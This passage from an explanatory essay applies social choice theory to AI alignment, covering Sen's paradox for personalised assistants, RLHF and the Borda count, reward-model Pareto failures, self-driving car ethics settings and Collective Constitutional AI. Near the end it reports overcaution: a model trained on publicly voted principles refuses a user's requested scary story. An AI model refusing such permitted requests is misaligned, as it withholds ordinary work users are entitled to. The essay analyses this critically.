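A model that treats all users alike can produce only the first two rows. Either Ruth or Leo gets an assistant they don't want, but this is an ordinary disagreement, not Sen's paradox. The two rows differ in both assistants, so neither user has a protected sphere. The Pareto condition does not apply either, because Ruth and Leo disagree about which row is better.

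Personalisation makes the third and fourth rows possible. Ruth prefers a strict assistant for herself whatever Leo has, and Leo prefers a permissive one for himself whatever Ruth has. If they choose their own settings, the result is the third row. But they both prefer the fourth row, in which Ruth has the permissive assistant and Leo has the strict one. The developer has to overrule either their private choices or their unanimous preference. Sen's paradox arises here only because the developer has made it possible to treat the two users differently.

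Personalisation removes the conflict if users care less about what other people's assistants do than about what their own does. With the points from the story of the book, each user gives one point to their own assistant and two to the other's. The total is then −1 if they choose for themselves and 1 if their settings are swapped, so a developer who maximised total satisfaction would give both users an assistant they don't want. Preferences as intrusive as Ruth's and Leo's seem unlikely for harsh jokes but are easier to imagine for advice about abortion.

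### What Sen's theorem supports

Sen proved that every rule breaks either the Pareto condition or minimal liberalism for some rankings. Mishra concludes that a universally aligned model always violates somebody's private ethical preferences. This does not follow, because Sen's result guarantees a conflict only for some rankings. If Ruth and Leo each care only about their own assistant, for example, the developer can satisfy both of them completely. How often users' preferences conflict in the way Sen described is an empirical question.

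Even when their preferences conflict, the developer does not have to violate the private ones. The developer can let Ruth and Leo choose their own settings, although both would prefer a swap. This respects their private choices but gives up the Pareto condition, and it is close to what Sen concluded. Mishra's conclusion follows only if the developer insists on the Pareto condition.

Mishra could reply that a model aligned with all of Ruth's values must also respect what she thinks about Leo's assistant. On this definition, universal alignment fails whenever two people want incompatible things, which is true but obvious without a theorem. The reply also changes the complaint, because a model that lets Ruth and Leo choose for themselves fails to satisfy their external preferences, not their private ones.

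A simpler argument does count against much of current practice. When users want different answers to the same prompt, as in the roast example, a policy that doesn't depend on who is asking must disappoint some of them. Which users it disappoints depends on how training combines the raters' views.

### From rankings to rewards

Dai and Fleisig set out the main differences between RLHF and an election. An election has a short, fixed list of candidates, and theorists usually assume that every voter ranks all of them. In RLHF, raters see only a few samples from an endless range of possible outputs, and only a few raters see each output. An election also only has to produce a winner, whereas a developer needs a score for any output, including those that nobody has rated.

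Dai and Fleisig therefore adapt some conditions from voting theory to scores. In their version of unanimity, if everyone in the population values one output above another by more than some margin, the reward model must score the first output higher by more than that margin. The condition covers people who never rated anything and outputs that no rater saw. Other conditions, such as the one that forbids ties, have no clear equivalent for scores.

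Because of these differences, theorems about elections do not automatically apply to RLHF, but disagreement remains. More generally, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes every method of learning from preferences as an implicit rule for making collective decisions.

For standard reward models, that rule is close to the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that if training has unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and can give each output any score, it ranks outputs by how often they win on average. The reason lies in the condition for the best fit. For each output y, with the average taken over the outputs z that it could face,

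average of 1 / [1 + exp(r(z) − r(y))] = average share of raters who prefer y to z.

The left side is the model's predicted win rate for y, and the right side is y's actual win rate. A higher reward for y increases its predicted chance of beating each opponent, so outputs with higher average win rates must have higher rewards.

In Mishra's table, 45% of raters prefer output 2 to output 1 and 75% prefer it to output 3, for a total of 1.20. The totals for outputs 3 and 1 are 0.95 and 0.85. If we set the average reward to zero, the fitted rewards are about 0.27 for output 2, −0.07 for output 3 and −0.20 for output 1. The reward model therefore predicts that 62% of raters prefer output 2 to output 1, although 55% prefer output 1. If the starting model gives all three equally often and the penalty weight is 0.1, as in one of the cases for the roast, the trained model gives output 2 about 96% of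 the time.

Small changes to the data can alter the result. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers keep only the majority's verdict on each pair, treating the size of the majority as noise. This turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. In Mishra's table each output wins one contest, so all three get the same reward, and training doesn't change how the model chooses among them.

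Adding paraphrases can also change which output wins. Suppose the comparisons also include two rewordings of output 1 that raters like exactly as much as the original. Against each version of output 1, 70% of raters prefer output 3, while only 45% prefer output 2. Output 3 now takes the lead with a total of 2.35 to output 2's 2.10, although no rater has changed their opinion. Halpern and colleagues consider this problem especially natural for language models, which often produce the same answer in many wordings. They describe a remedy that gives less weight to outputs with many close neighbours, although somebody still has to decide what counts as close.

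The Borda count also does not reflect how much is at stake for each person. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains an assistant for university applicants on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. The high-income customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college, so the assistant learns to mention it less. This is slightly better for most users but much worse for those who need the grant. More feedback of the same kind would not solve the problem, because comparisons alone do not in general reveal which answer is better on average.

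One response is to limit how much anyone can lose. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives methods that maximise total welfare while keeping harm to individuals or groups within set bounds. This could protect the low-income applicants if the developer knows how much the information is worth to them. But what applicants read about financial aid is mostly their own business, and the assistant could also ask users whether they want to hear about grants.

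### When everyone prefers the answer with the lower score

The Borda count always respects unanimous preferences, and so does a reward model that can give each output any score. Real reward models calculate scores from features of the text, so the scores of different outputs depend on each other. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that such models can therefore fail to respect unanimous preferences, which violates the Pareto condition.

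Their proof concerns linear reward models, which add up an answer's features after multiplying each by a weight. Call the two features in their example frankness and detail. Two-thirds of raters, say, like both equally, while the rest dislike frankness and don't care about detail. Three answers have these features:

| Answer | Frankness | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

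The larger group ranks them A, B, C, and the smaller group ranks them C, B, A. The raters split in the same proportions on every pair, so the best fit puts B's reward halfway between A's and C's. The model can achieve this with a positive weight on frankness and zero weight on detail.

Suppose each answer also has a near-copy, similar enough to the original that the weights hardly change. The copy of C has slightly less frankness (−0.01) and slightly more detail (0.02). The larger group prefers the copy to C because it gains more detail than it loses frankness, and the smaller group prefers it because it is less frank. Yet the reward model scores the copy below C, because it has learned to reward frankness and gives detail almost no weight. The raters' disagreement about the big differences determined those weights, so their agreement about the small difference had almost no effect.

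Ge and colleagues show that this can happen with a broad family of fitting methods, including the standard one. These methods can also fail pairwise majority consistency, which requires the model to adopt the majority's verdict on every pair if those verdicts form a ranking the model can represent. Using only majority verdicts as data can fix the second failure but not the first. They also construct a variant of the Copeland rule that satisfies both conditions, so the failures are a weakness of particular methods and not an impossibility result like Arrow's theorem.

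A more flexible reward model does not necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, extended the Pareto failure to reward models that use polynomials of any fixed degree and to simple neural networks with one hidden layer. They also found that the choice of data can partly fix the problem. Under suitable assumptions, a linear reward model respects unanimity if the differences between compared answers are all the same size and cover all directions evenly, although it can still contradict a consistent majority.

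These results prove that failures can occur, but they do not measure how often large reward models fail. Large groups of raters also rarely agree unanimously. Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem is more relevant when the "voters" are a handful of written principles, as in constitutional AI, where an answer could be both less helpful and more toxic than another and still receive a higher reward. Mishra's argument therefore cannot take the Pareto condition for granted. A user whose private wishes lose out in standard training may not even be guaranteed that the system will respect the preferences everyone shares.

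### Choosing by lottery

Since cycles leave no output that beats all the others, some researchers suggest picking an output at random, with carefully set probabilities. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities that no other output or lottery can beat. If we draw one output from it and another from any rival, raters will on average prefer the first at least as often as the second.

When three outputs form a cycle, the maximal lottery gives each one a probability proportional to the margin of victory between the other two. In Mishra's table, output 2 beats output 3 by 50 percentage points, output 3 beats output 1 by 40, and output 1 beats output 2 by 10. The lottery therefore has a 50% chance of choosing output 1, which the Borda count ranks last, a 40% chance of choosing output 2 and a 10% chance of choosing output 3.

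Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, recommend replacing RLHF with these lotteries. In their example, five people choose a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red gets 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2, so standard training would favour red although most people like blue best. A maximal lottery always picks blue, because it gives all the probability to any option that beats every other head to head.

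The example also shows how raters could manipulate the Borda count. If the three who like blue pretend to prefer green to red, red drops to 4 points, green rises to 5, and blue wins with 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues list this incentive among the risks of RLHF, whereas Dai and Fleisig consider it less pressing when there are very many outputs and the result is a score instead of a winner. Dai and Fleisig are probably right about individual raters, who seldom know which outputs are close competitors, but an organised group with a clear aim would find manipulation easier.

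Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that developers can approximate a maximal lottery with Nash learning from human feedback. This method trains two competing policies, each to produce answers that people would prefer to the other's, instead of scoring answers on a reward model's single scale. Halpern and colleagues report that Gölz and others showed that, when raters' choices follow the standard model, the method limits the worst-case loss of average welfare about as well as is possible using only anonymous comparisons.

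For an individual user, though, a lottery is not much of an improvement. Suppose users are divided the same way as the raters in Mishra's table. If the model always gives output 2, 45% of users get their first choice. The maximal lottery lowers this to 35.5%, because the model draws its answer without regard to who is asking. If users could choose for themselves, all would get their first choice.

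A lottery makes more sense when the same decision applies to everyone and a cycle leaves no clear winner. Dai and Fleisig therefore distinguish preferences that a developer can personalise from judgments that must affect all users. Only the second kind needs a voting rule, but deciding which questions fall into that group is a moral choice that must be made before any vote.

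## Self-driving cars: one ethics for all or a setting for each owner

A self-driving car whose brakes fail may have to either hit several pedestrians or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger. Someone has to decide in advance what the car will do. Society can set one rule for all cars, which philosophers call a mandatory ethics setting, or let each owner choose, which they call a personal ethics setting. A personal setting lets owners choose how their car behaves in a crash as they would choose the tone of their own AI assistant, although other people may die as a result.

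### Approving of one car and buying another

For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys of people in the United States, recruited through Mechanical Turk. In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Their median answer for the most moral programming was 85 on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise deaths). Support was lower when fewer lives were at stake, and only 23% of the 451 participants in the second survey approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

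In the third survey, 259 people imagined themselves in the car, in some versions with a family member. On average they still rated the sacrifice as moral, but their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them and their relative was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for one that would protect them. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten others got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for other people to have, but only 33 as a car to buy.

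A person can thus hold collective and individual preferences that conflict, without necessarily being confused. Other people's cars may kill her when she is walking, and her own car may kill her when she is riding in it, so she is safest if everyone else's car minimises deaths and hers protects her.

A law could close the gap, but participants did not want one. In the fifth survey, of 376 people, average agreement with legally enforcing the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint of the scale even when it would save ten lives. In the sixth survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that regulation could therefore increase deaths by delaying the switch to safer cars.

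A mandatory setting could plausibly lead to more deaths than it prevents if it deters people from switching to self-driving cars. Bonnefon and colleagues cite an estimate that these cars could eliminate up to 90% of accidents. Suppose a country has 1,000 road deaths a year, and 900 would be prevented if everyone switched. Even if all the other 100 deaths came from dilemmas and a mandatory setting halved them, it would save only 50 lives. If it also deterred 6% of drivers from switching, and they account for 6% of the preventable deaths, 54 preventable deaths would still occur. But the surveys measured what people said about a product that none of them could buy, and Bonnefon and colleagues think the gap may not last.

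### A vote among 1.3 million people

If society is to set the rule, it needs a way to find out what people want. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built one using answers from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors to judge crashes. Each session shows 13 dilemmas in which a car's brakes have failed and it must kill one of two groups. The groups differ in whether they are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many they include of each of 20 types, such as pregnant women, male athletes and dogs. The data contain 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, about 14 each.

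The system works in four steps, of which collecting these choices is the first. The second is to fit a separate model to each respondent. The model has 23 weights, one for each feature of an outcome, including the total number of victims. If β stands for a respondent's weights, and x and z for the features of two outcomes, the chance that the respondent prefers x to z is

P(x preferred to z) = Φ(β · (x − z)).

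The expression in brackets lists how the outcomes differ, the multiplication by β adds up these differences according to their weights, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the sum into a probability. It does the same job as the exponential formula in RLHF. The third step averages the weights of all N respondents into one model:

average β = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_N) / N.

In the fourth step, the car uses the average weights to calculate a score for each available outcome and picks the highest, because it has no time in an emergency to run 1.3 million models. Noothigattu and colleagues intend this only for cases where the car cannot avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle it.

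The fourth step counts as a vote because of a theorem by Noothigattu and colleagues. They treat the averaged model as a population whose rankings vary at random around the average scores. They prove that the outcome with the highest score then wins or ties for first under any voting rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for rising in people's rankings. Plurality, the Borda count and the Copeland rule qualify. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the result to other ways of defining the better option, including one based on what a majority prefers.

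The voting rules all pick the same winner here, unlike in the earlier examples, because the third step has already averaged away the voters' disagreement. The averaged model treats every voter as the same average person with some random variation, so there are no factions or cycles. Averaging has already done most of a voting rule's job, which is to combine the voters' preferences.

### Who disappears in the average

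Suppose 60% of respondents give a weight of 1 to sparing pedestrians over passengers, and 40% give it a weight of −1. The average is 0.2, so a car that follows the average spares the pedestrians whenever this feature decides the outcome. The minority therefore never gets its way in these crashes, rather than getting it 40% of the time.

A minority can also win for a questionable reason. If the 40% have a weight of −2, the average becomes 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and the car spares the passengers. In a vote between two outcomes that differ by one unit of this feature, the individual models would still give the pedestrians a narrow majority, since 0.6 × Φ(1) + 0.4 × Φ(−2) is about 51%. In this model, people who choose more consistently get larger weights, so they count for more in the average whether or not they care more.

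Noothigattu and colleagues tested how often such reversals happen by comparing the averaged model's choice with the Borda winner among the individual models. On 3,000 test dilemmas, the two agreed 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. This suggests that averaging works well in typical cases, but the overall rate may not reflect the close cases where factions matter most. Nor does the agreement show that the individual models are right. In simulations with 20 voters and five options, 30 choices per voter led to the correct winner 84.3% of the time, and Moral Machine visitors made only about half as many choices. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the resulting error to cancel out across so many people, and cite later work that improves the individual models by learning them together.

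Averaging gives little weight to the views of small national groups, as it does to those of other minorities. Every respondent counts equally, so a country that supplies 1% of them moves the average by only 1% of the distance between its view and everyone else's. A country's influence depends on how many of its people visited the website, which has little to do with how many will be on its roads. The website's creators reported in 2018 that respondents in a group of countries including Japan and Taiwan preferred sparing the young over the old less strongly than those elsewhere. If cars in Japan followed a single average, their rule would mostly reflect the views of people in other countries.

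Developers could easily calculate a separate average for each country, and a car could switch at the border, as it already must for speed limits. Noothigattu and colleagues also suggest summarising the population with several models instead of one, which would keep some of its factions distinct. They don't settle how to combine those models into a decision, and their theorem would no longer guarantee that the choice of voting rule makes no difference.

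### What dilemma surveys can show

A more basic objection is that these choices are poor evidence about how cars should behave. The respondents volunteered, and many may have clicked through a session as a game. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that respondents may have been poorly informed or hasty, and contrast them with the few dozen donors, volunteers, staff and recipients who helped design a similar system for a food charity in Pittsburgh. Some of these participants made as many as 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy.

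More careful respondents would still be answering the wrong question if the dilemmas leave out what matters. Respondents to a Moral Machine dilemma are told for certain who will die, whereas a real car has only estimates. Its programming affects people's safety mostly through ordinary decisions, such as how much room to leave a cyclist or how fast to approach a crossing. The dilemmas also include facts that arguably should not count. Showing respondents a doctor and an athlete invites them to compare the worth of the two lives, and their answers cannot show whether they want cars to make such comparisons at all.

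These objections are stronger against basing driving policy on the answers than against surveys in general. Bonnefon and colleagues found that people may refuse to buy a car they approve of, which is useful to know even if the crash they were asked about never happens.

### The ethical knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, consider letting the passenger decide instead. They imagine a knob with three modes. The altruistic mode always sacrifices the passengers to save others, the egoistic mode always sacrifices others to save the passengers, and the impartial mode counts everyone equally and can minimise deaths. When the passenger's life is not at stake, the knob has no effect and the car minimises deaths.

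Contissa and colleagues cite Jason Millar, who argued in 2015 that a technology that carries out moral choices acts as a proxy for someone, and that this should be the user, not the designer. The law offers some support for this. Many legal systems excuse people who harm others to escape a present danger to their own lives, so a driver who stays on course to save himself may avoid punishment even if several pedestrians die. A programmer who makes the same choice for the car is not in danger and may not have this defence. They suggest that the knob could restore it by returning the choice to the person at risk. The knob would also let people adapt the car to their circumstances, for example when they have a child on board.

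Since real crashes involve probabilities, "The Ethical Knob" also describes a knob that turns continuously. Its position x is the weight given to the passenger's life, and another person's life gets 1 − x. The car multiplies each person's weight by their chance of death and takes the course with the lower result. Suppose x is 0.6, swerving would kill the passenger with probability 0.5, and driving on would kill a pedestrian with probability 0.9. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and driving on scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk is 0.7 instead, driving on scores 0.28 and the car drives on, although an impartial car (x = 0.5) would still swerve.

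At a setting of 0.95, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain rather than expose its passenger to a risk above about 5%. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be legal and leave each legal system to decide how selfish a setting may be. They also expect people who choose selfish settings to pay more for insurance, but a higher premium would not protect a pedestrian from an owner who can afford it.

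### Why everyone might want the same rule

Contissa and colleagues also report the opposing argument of Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, who argued in 2016 that personal settings lead to results nobody wants. They claimed that a mandatory setting to minimise the risk of harm is in everyone's considered interest, even though it sometimes sacrifices the car's own occupants.

Suppose a crash must kill either one passenger or three other people, and you have an equal chance of being any of the four. Your risk of dying is 3/4 if all cars protect their passengers and 1/4 if all cars minimise deaths. But you can always reduce your own risk by choosing a car that protects you.

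| | Other cars minimise deaths | Other cars protect their passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Your car minimises deaths | 1/4 | 1 |
| Your car protects you | 0 | 3/4 |

Choosing self-protection saves you in the one position out of four where your own car decides, so it subtracts 1/4 from your risk whatever other people choose. But if everyone chooses it, each person's risk is 3/4, compared with 1/4 if no one does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the case of the two readers who each have a copy of the book.

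The best reason for overruling Prude and Lewd's shared preference was that it depended on what each wanted the other to read. But with self-driving cars, people agree on the mandatory rule because each of them wants to survive. Removing all external preferences would leave their agreement intact, so there is much less reason to let private choice prevail over it.

However, this agreement depends on how likely each person is to be the passenger. Let q be your chance of being the passenger if you are in such a crash. Your risk of dying is q if all cars minimise deaths and 1 − q if all cars protect their passengers, so you gain from a mandatory rule to minimise deaths only if q is below 1/2. Someone who drives everywhere and rarely walks might have a q of 0.6, and would be safer if every car protected its passengers. People who never ride in cars have a q of zero and gain the most from the mandatory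 rule. The rule reduces total deaths, but it is in everyone's interest only if people's exposure to risk is fairly similar or frequent drivers do not know their own exposure.

The calculation also assumes that the number of self-driving cars stays the same. If many buyers refused a car with the mandatory setting, as Bonnefon and colleagues' participants said they would, the rule could lose its advantage.

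### Is the choice private?

A personal setting would be easiest to defend if crash behaviour belonged to the owner's protected sphere, but a choice between the death of the passenger and the deaths of three pedestrians involves far more than the owner's private matters. The egoistic mode is also a clear case for collective rules under Mill's harm principle, since it injures particular people who never agreed to it and cannot change the setting.

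A supporter of the knob can reply that few things are more personal than the owner's own life, which is at stake. This is a good reason not to blame a terrified driver for saving himself, but a weaker reason for letting an owner plan the same choice in advance. The legal excuse usually requires a present danger that the person cannot otherwise avoid, and an owner setting the knob in a garage faces no such danger. Contissa and colleagues think the excuse may still apply because the owner foresees the danger, but they question whether it would cover a very selfish setting when the risk to the passenger is remote.

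The case for letting each owner choose is stronger for the altruistic mode. An owner who rides alone and would rather die than kill a pedestrian doesn't reduce anyone else's protection by choosing it. A knob that ranges only from impartial to altruistic would leave that decision to the owner while keeping the protection a common rule gives everyone else. Even then, the owner could not decide for other passengers, especially children.

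Lin (2014), in *Here's a Terrible Idea*, rejected adjustable ethics settings. According to Contissa and colleagues, he argued that a manufacturer who offers an illegal setting would share the liability for its use. *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* proposes a compromise in which the law prescribes the default setting. This could work well for altruism, but a default that owners can change to self-protection would not solve the prisoner's dilemma, because each owner would still gain by changing it. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues against both personal and mandatory settings, but engineers would still influence how a car without an explicit rule behaves in a crash.

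### The German rules

Germany has gone further than most countries in legislating on these questions. Its Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, chaired by a former constitutional judge, published 20 rules in 2017. One requires cars to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. Another prohibits any distinction between people by age, gender or physical or mental constitution, which conflicts with using much of the Moral Machine data. Under the same rule, victims must not be offset against one another, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", and people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people.

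These statements are hard to reconcile, and the commission admitted that it had not reached full agreement. Its argument for reducing injuries resembles Gogoll and Müller's. If the programming lowers every road user's risk equally, then before anyone knows who the victims will be, it is in everyone's interest, including theirs. The same is true of a vaccine that harms a few people who can't be identified in advance. As the frequent driver shows, a rule that minimises deaths may not lower everyone's risk equally. Despite its argument, the commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several others, except perhaps when all of them are already in immediate danger.

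The commission also worried about autonomy. On a mountain road, a human driver can choose between going over the cliff and risking the lives of children ahead. If a programmer makes that choice for him, even correctly, someone else has decided whether he lives. The commission's ban on sacrificing uninvolved people still leaves little room for an egoistic mode, although this concern might seem to favour an owner's setting and the commission said that people have no general duty to sacrifice themselves.

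Mercedes caused alarm in 2016 when the press reported that one of its managers had said its cars would put their occupants first. Daimler, which then owned the brand, replied that the reports misrepresented the manager's statement and that it would do what the law and social acceptance allowed, according to the trade site Autohub.

Germany's parliament passed an act on autonomous driving in 2021. It requires an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority and does not weigh lives by personal characteristics. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the transport ministry's ordinance on approving and operating such vehicles, added detailed rules. Under the ordinance, if a car can save its occupants only by endangering other people's lives, it must not rank those people's protection below that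 of its occupants. This requirement remains in the ordinance as amended in May 2026.

This excludes the egoistic mode in vehicles the ordinance covers. An owner could not lawfully add such a mode later, because any change to an approved vehicle needs the consent of the Federal Motor Transport Authority. If someone alters the vehicle without that consent, the authority must withdraw the permit. The ordinance excludes the altruistic mode less clearly, but it gives the safety of occupants the highest priority, alongside that of everyone else.

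In 2026 the research service of the Bundestag, the German parliament, described Germany as an international pioneer in legislation on automated driving, and its overview used the robotaxi as the example of a fully self-driving car. Robotaxis further weaken the case for letting owners choose the ethical setting, because the owner is typically a company with no life at stake in a crash. The company could in principle let each rider choose, but the German ordinance would not allow it to offer the egoistic mode, the option that most distinguishes a personal setting from a mandatory one.

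The German rules only partly settle the example of the one passenger and the three others. A car may not let the three die merely because the passenger is the customer. Neither the act nor the ordinance contains an express rule that three lives outweigh one, so the manufacturer still has to decide how much weight to give the number of lives.

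## Public votes on a chatbot's principles: what consensus keeps and drops

A parliament can set one rule for every self-driving car on its country's roads. AI assistants serve people in many countries at once, and some developers have asked samples of the public directly how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into AI, let about 1,000 Americans propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers then trained a model on the winning principles. They believe this had not been done before. The public has a strong claim to decide how self-driving cars behave because other people may die, but participants in this vote were partly deciding what an assistant would say to someone else in private.

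### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region. Recruits had to have read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because people without that background had submitted off-topic statements during trials. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, and participants had to cast 30 votes before adding any. In total, participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

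The Collective Intelligence Project then removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant or duplicate, as well as demands that training could not meet, such as that the AI report illegal activity. This left 275 statements. Democracy Technologies' *Can Alignment Assemblies Bring Democracy to Silicon Valley?* reports that the project took no money from the developers and kept editorial control. This made the moderators more independent of Anthropic, but they still had to make many judgement calls.

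To decide how many statements to keep, the researchers counted the distinct ideas in the constitution that Anthropic's staff had written and found 95. They then selected public statements, starting with those that had the most consensus, until they also had 95 ideas. They merged statements that overlapped and reworded what remained as instructions for training. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The final list had 75 principles.

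In its 2023 announcement of the results, *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic says it was unsure whether it was right to merge similar statements. It merged ten statements about bias and objectivity into four principles, for example. Near-duplicates can distort a count, as the paraphrases of output 1 did in Mishra's voting example, but ten people writing similar statements may also show that the idea matters to many people.

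### Measuring consensus across groups

The researchers did not simply keep the statements with the most votes. Polis first sorts participants into groups that tend to vote alike, and here it found two. It then estimates how likely a random member of each group is to agree with a statement, and multiplies these estimates to get the statement's group-aware consensus score:

score = product over all groups of (agreeing votes + 1) / (all votes + 2).

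Adding 1 and 2 gives an estimate of one half for a group that has not voted yet and keeps a few early votes from producing an extreme result. Suppose one group has 600 people, the other has 400, and everyone votes on two statements.

| | Agreement among the 600 | Agreement among the 400 | Overall agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 90% | 30% | 66% | 541/602 × 121/402 ≈ 0.27 |
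| Statement Y | 65% | 65% | 65% | 391/602 × 261/402 ≈ 0.42 |

Statement Y wins, although slightly more people support statement X. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, which uses another name for the same score, says this is deliberate, to prevent a "tyranny of the majority". Even a small group can keep a statement's score low if its members unite against it.

In the 2023 experiment, the lowest score that earned a statement a place was 0.723. With two groups, a statement equally popular in both needs about 85% agreement in each, since 0.85 × 0.85 is about 0.72. Even if everyone in one group agrees, the statement fails if more than about 28% of the other group disagree or pass. This threshold is much more demanding than majority rule, but well short of the unanimity that the Pareto condition requires.

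The score protects groups, however, not individual dissenters. In the example, the 340 people who do not support X defeat it because most of them belong to the same group. The 350 who do not support Y are spread across both groups and fail to defeat it. If one supporter of Y changed her mind, its score would fall by less than 0.002. A dissenter's protection therefore depends on whether people who vote like her on other statements share her objection to this one, not on whether the statement is about her own private affairs.

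The score can also give too much weight to a small group. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two groups contain 70% and 30% of the participants. A statement with 60% support in each group scores 0.36. A statement supported by everyone in the smaller group but only 43% of the larger group has the same overall support but scores higher, at 0.43, even though most of the larger group does not support it.

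Blair and colleagues' main objection is that the score depends on a single division of people into groups. They applied the score to a survey of voters in the 2007 French presidential election, who could approve of as many candidates as they liked. It ranked the centrist François Bayrou 11th out of 12, although 47% of voters approved of him, including many who otherwise disagreed with each other. Blair and colleagues propose averaging over many divisions instead, one for each statement, between people who approve of it and people who don't. One such measure ranks Bayrou first.

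Blair and colleagues also found that the Polis ranking becomes unreliable when people vote on only a few of the statements. In simulations of how Polis chooses which statements to show, the ranking from sparse votes could even run opposite to the ranking from complete votes. On average, participants in the 2023 experiment voted on at most about one in seven of the 275 statements, which is in the range where Blair and colleagues saw problems. The errors may have mattered less here because the researchers needed a large set of popular statements rather than a single winner, but some statements near the cut-off could easily have ended up on the wrong side of it.

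### The statements that divided people

Most statements were not very controversial. The median score was 0.70, and votes on the median statement were about as one-sided as an 87.5% to 12.5% split with no passes. Some statements, including "AI should have emotion" and "AI should be an ordained minister", failed because few people in either group liked them.

Other statements were left out because the two groups disagreed about them. Huang and colleagues give two examples: that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. Both came from the researchers' own list of 21 statements, so participants had voted on whether the group or the individual should come first, and the procedure left out both answers. Another statement on that list, that the AI should protect free speech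 even when content is offensive, has no counterpart among the 75 principles.

Keeping only principles with consensus support gives the developer the most discretion on the questions where people disagree most. The model still has to respond when a user raises a divisive subject. If the principles don't say whether liberty or the common good should prevail, the answer depends on the model's earlier training, the remaining principles and the example prompts, all of which the developer controls.

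### A model that would not tell a scary story

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. Raters then compared the models in conversation, with 500 comparisons for each pair. The last two rows of the table show Elo scores, which are based on how often each model wins such comparisons.

| Test | Public's principles | Anthropic's principles |
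|---|---|---|
| Language and general knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness | 0 | 22 |

The models were equally capable and about equally helpful. Raters would choose the model with Anthropic's principles as the more harmless one about 53% of the time, a gap that was only just statistically significant. The clearest difference was in social bias. On a test of whether models fall back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information, the public's model was less biased in all nine areas, including age, religion and disability. The reduction in bias was especially large for disability, which only the public's principles mention.

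The public's principles did not change the model's political leaning. Both models gave answers closer to liberal Americans' than to conservatives'. The public's model resembled every political group two to three percentage points less, probably because it declined more often to give an opinion. These results are what one would expect from principles that both opinion groups accepted, since the principles call for balance and objectivity and offer little guidance on the questions that divide liberals and conservatives.

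One of the 75 principles is "Choose the response that is least scary." When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model with the public's principles refused, while the model with Anthropic's principles wrote one about a girl alone at home who hears a noise downstairs.

A participant who doesn't want a chatbot to frighten people could easily support this principle and still enjoy horror stories. The principle does not distinguish between frightening users unasked and writing a scary story they requested. In Sen's terms, the choice to read a scary story at home belongs in a person's protected sphere about as clearly as Lewd's choice to read his novel. But nobody voted on whether users could make an exception for themselves, and the vote turned a reasonable default into a limit on what they could have.

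This is a single example, and the list also includes principles in favour of helping users and respecting human autonomy. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they gave the model no guidance on what to do when principles conflict. They also had no direct measure of how well it followed any of them. Anthropic adds that using the same training prompts for both models was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles may have been irrelevant to those prompts. The experiment shows that developers can train a model on public principles without making it less capable, but it is weaker evidence of how closely the model did what the public wanted.

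### Judging answers instead of principles

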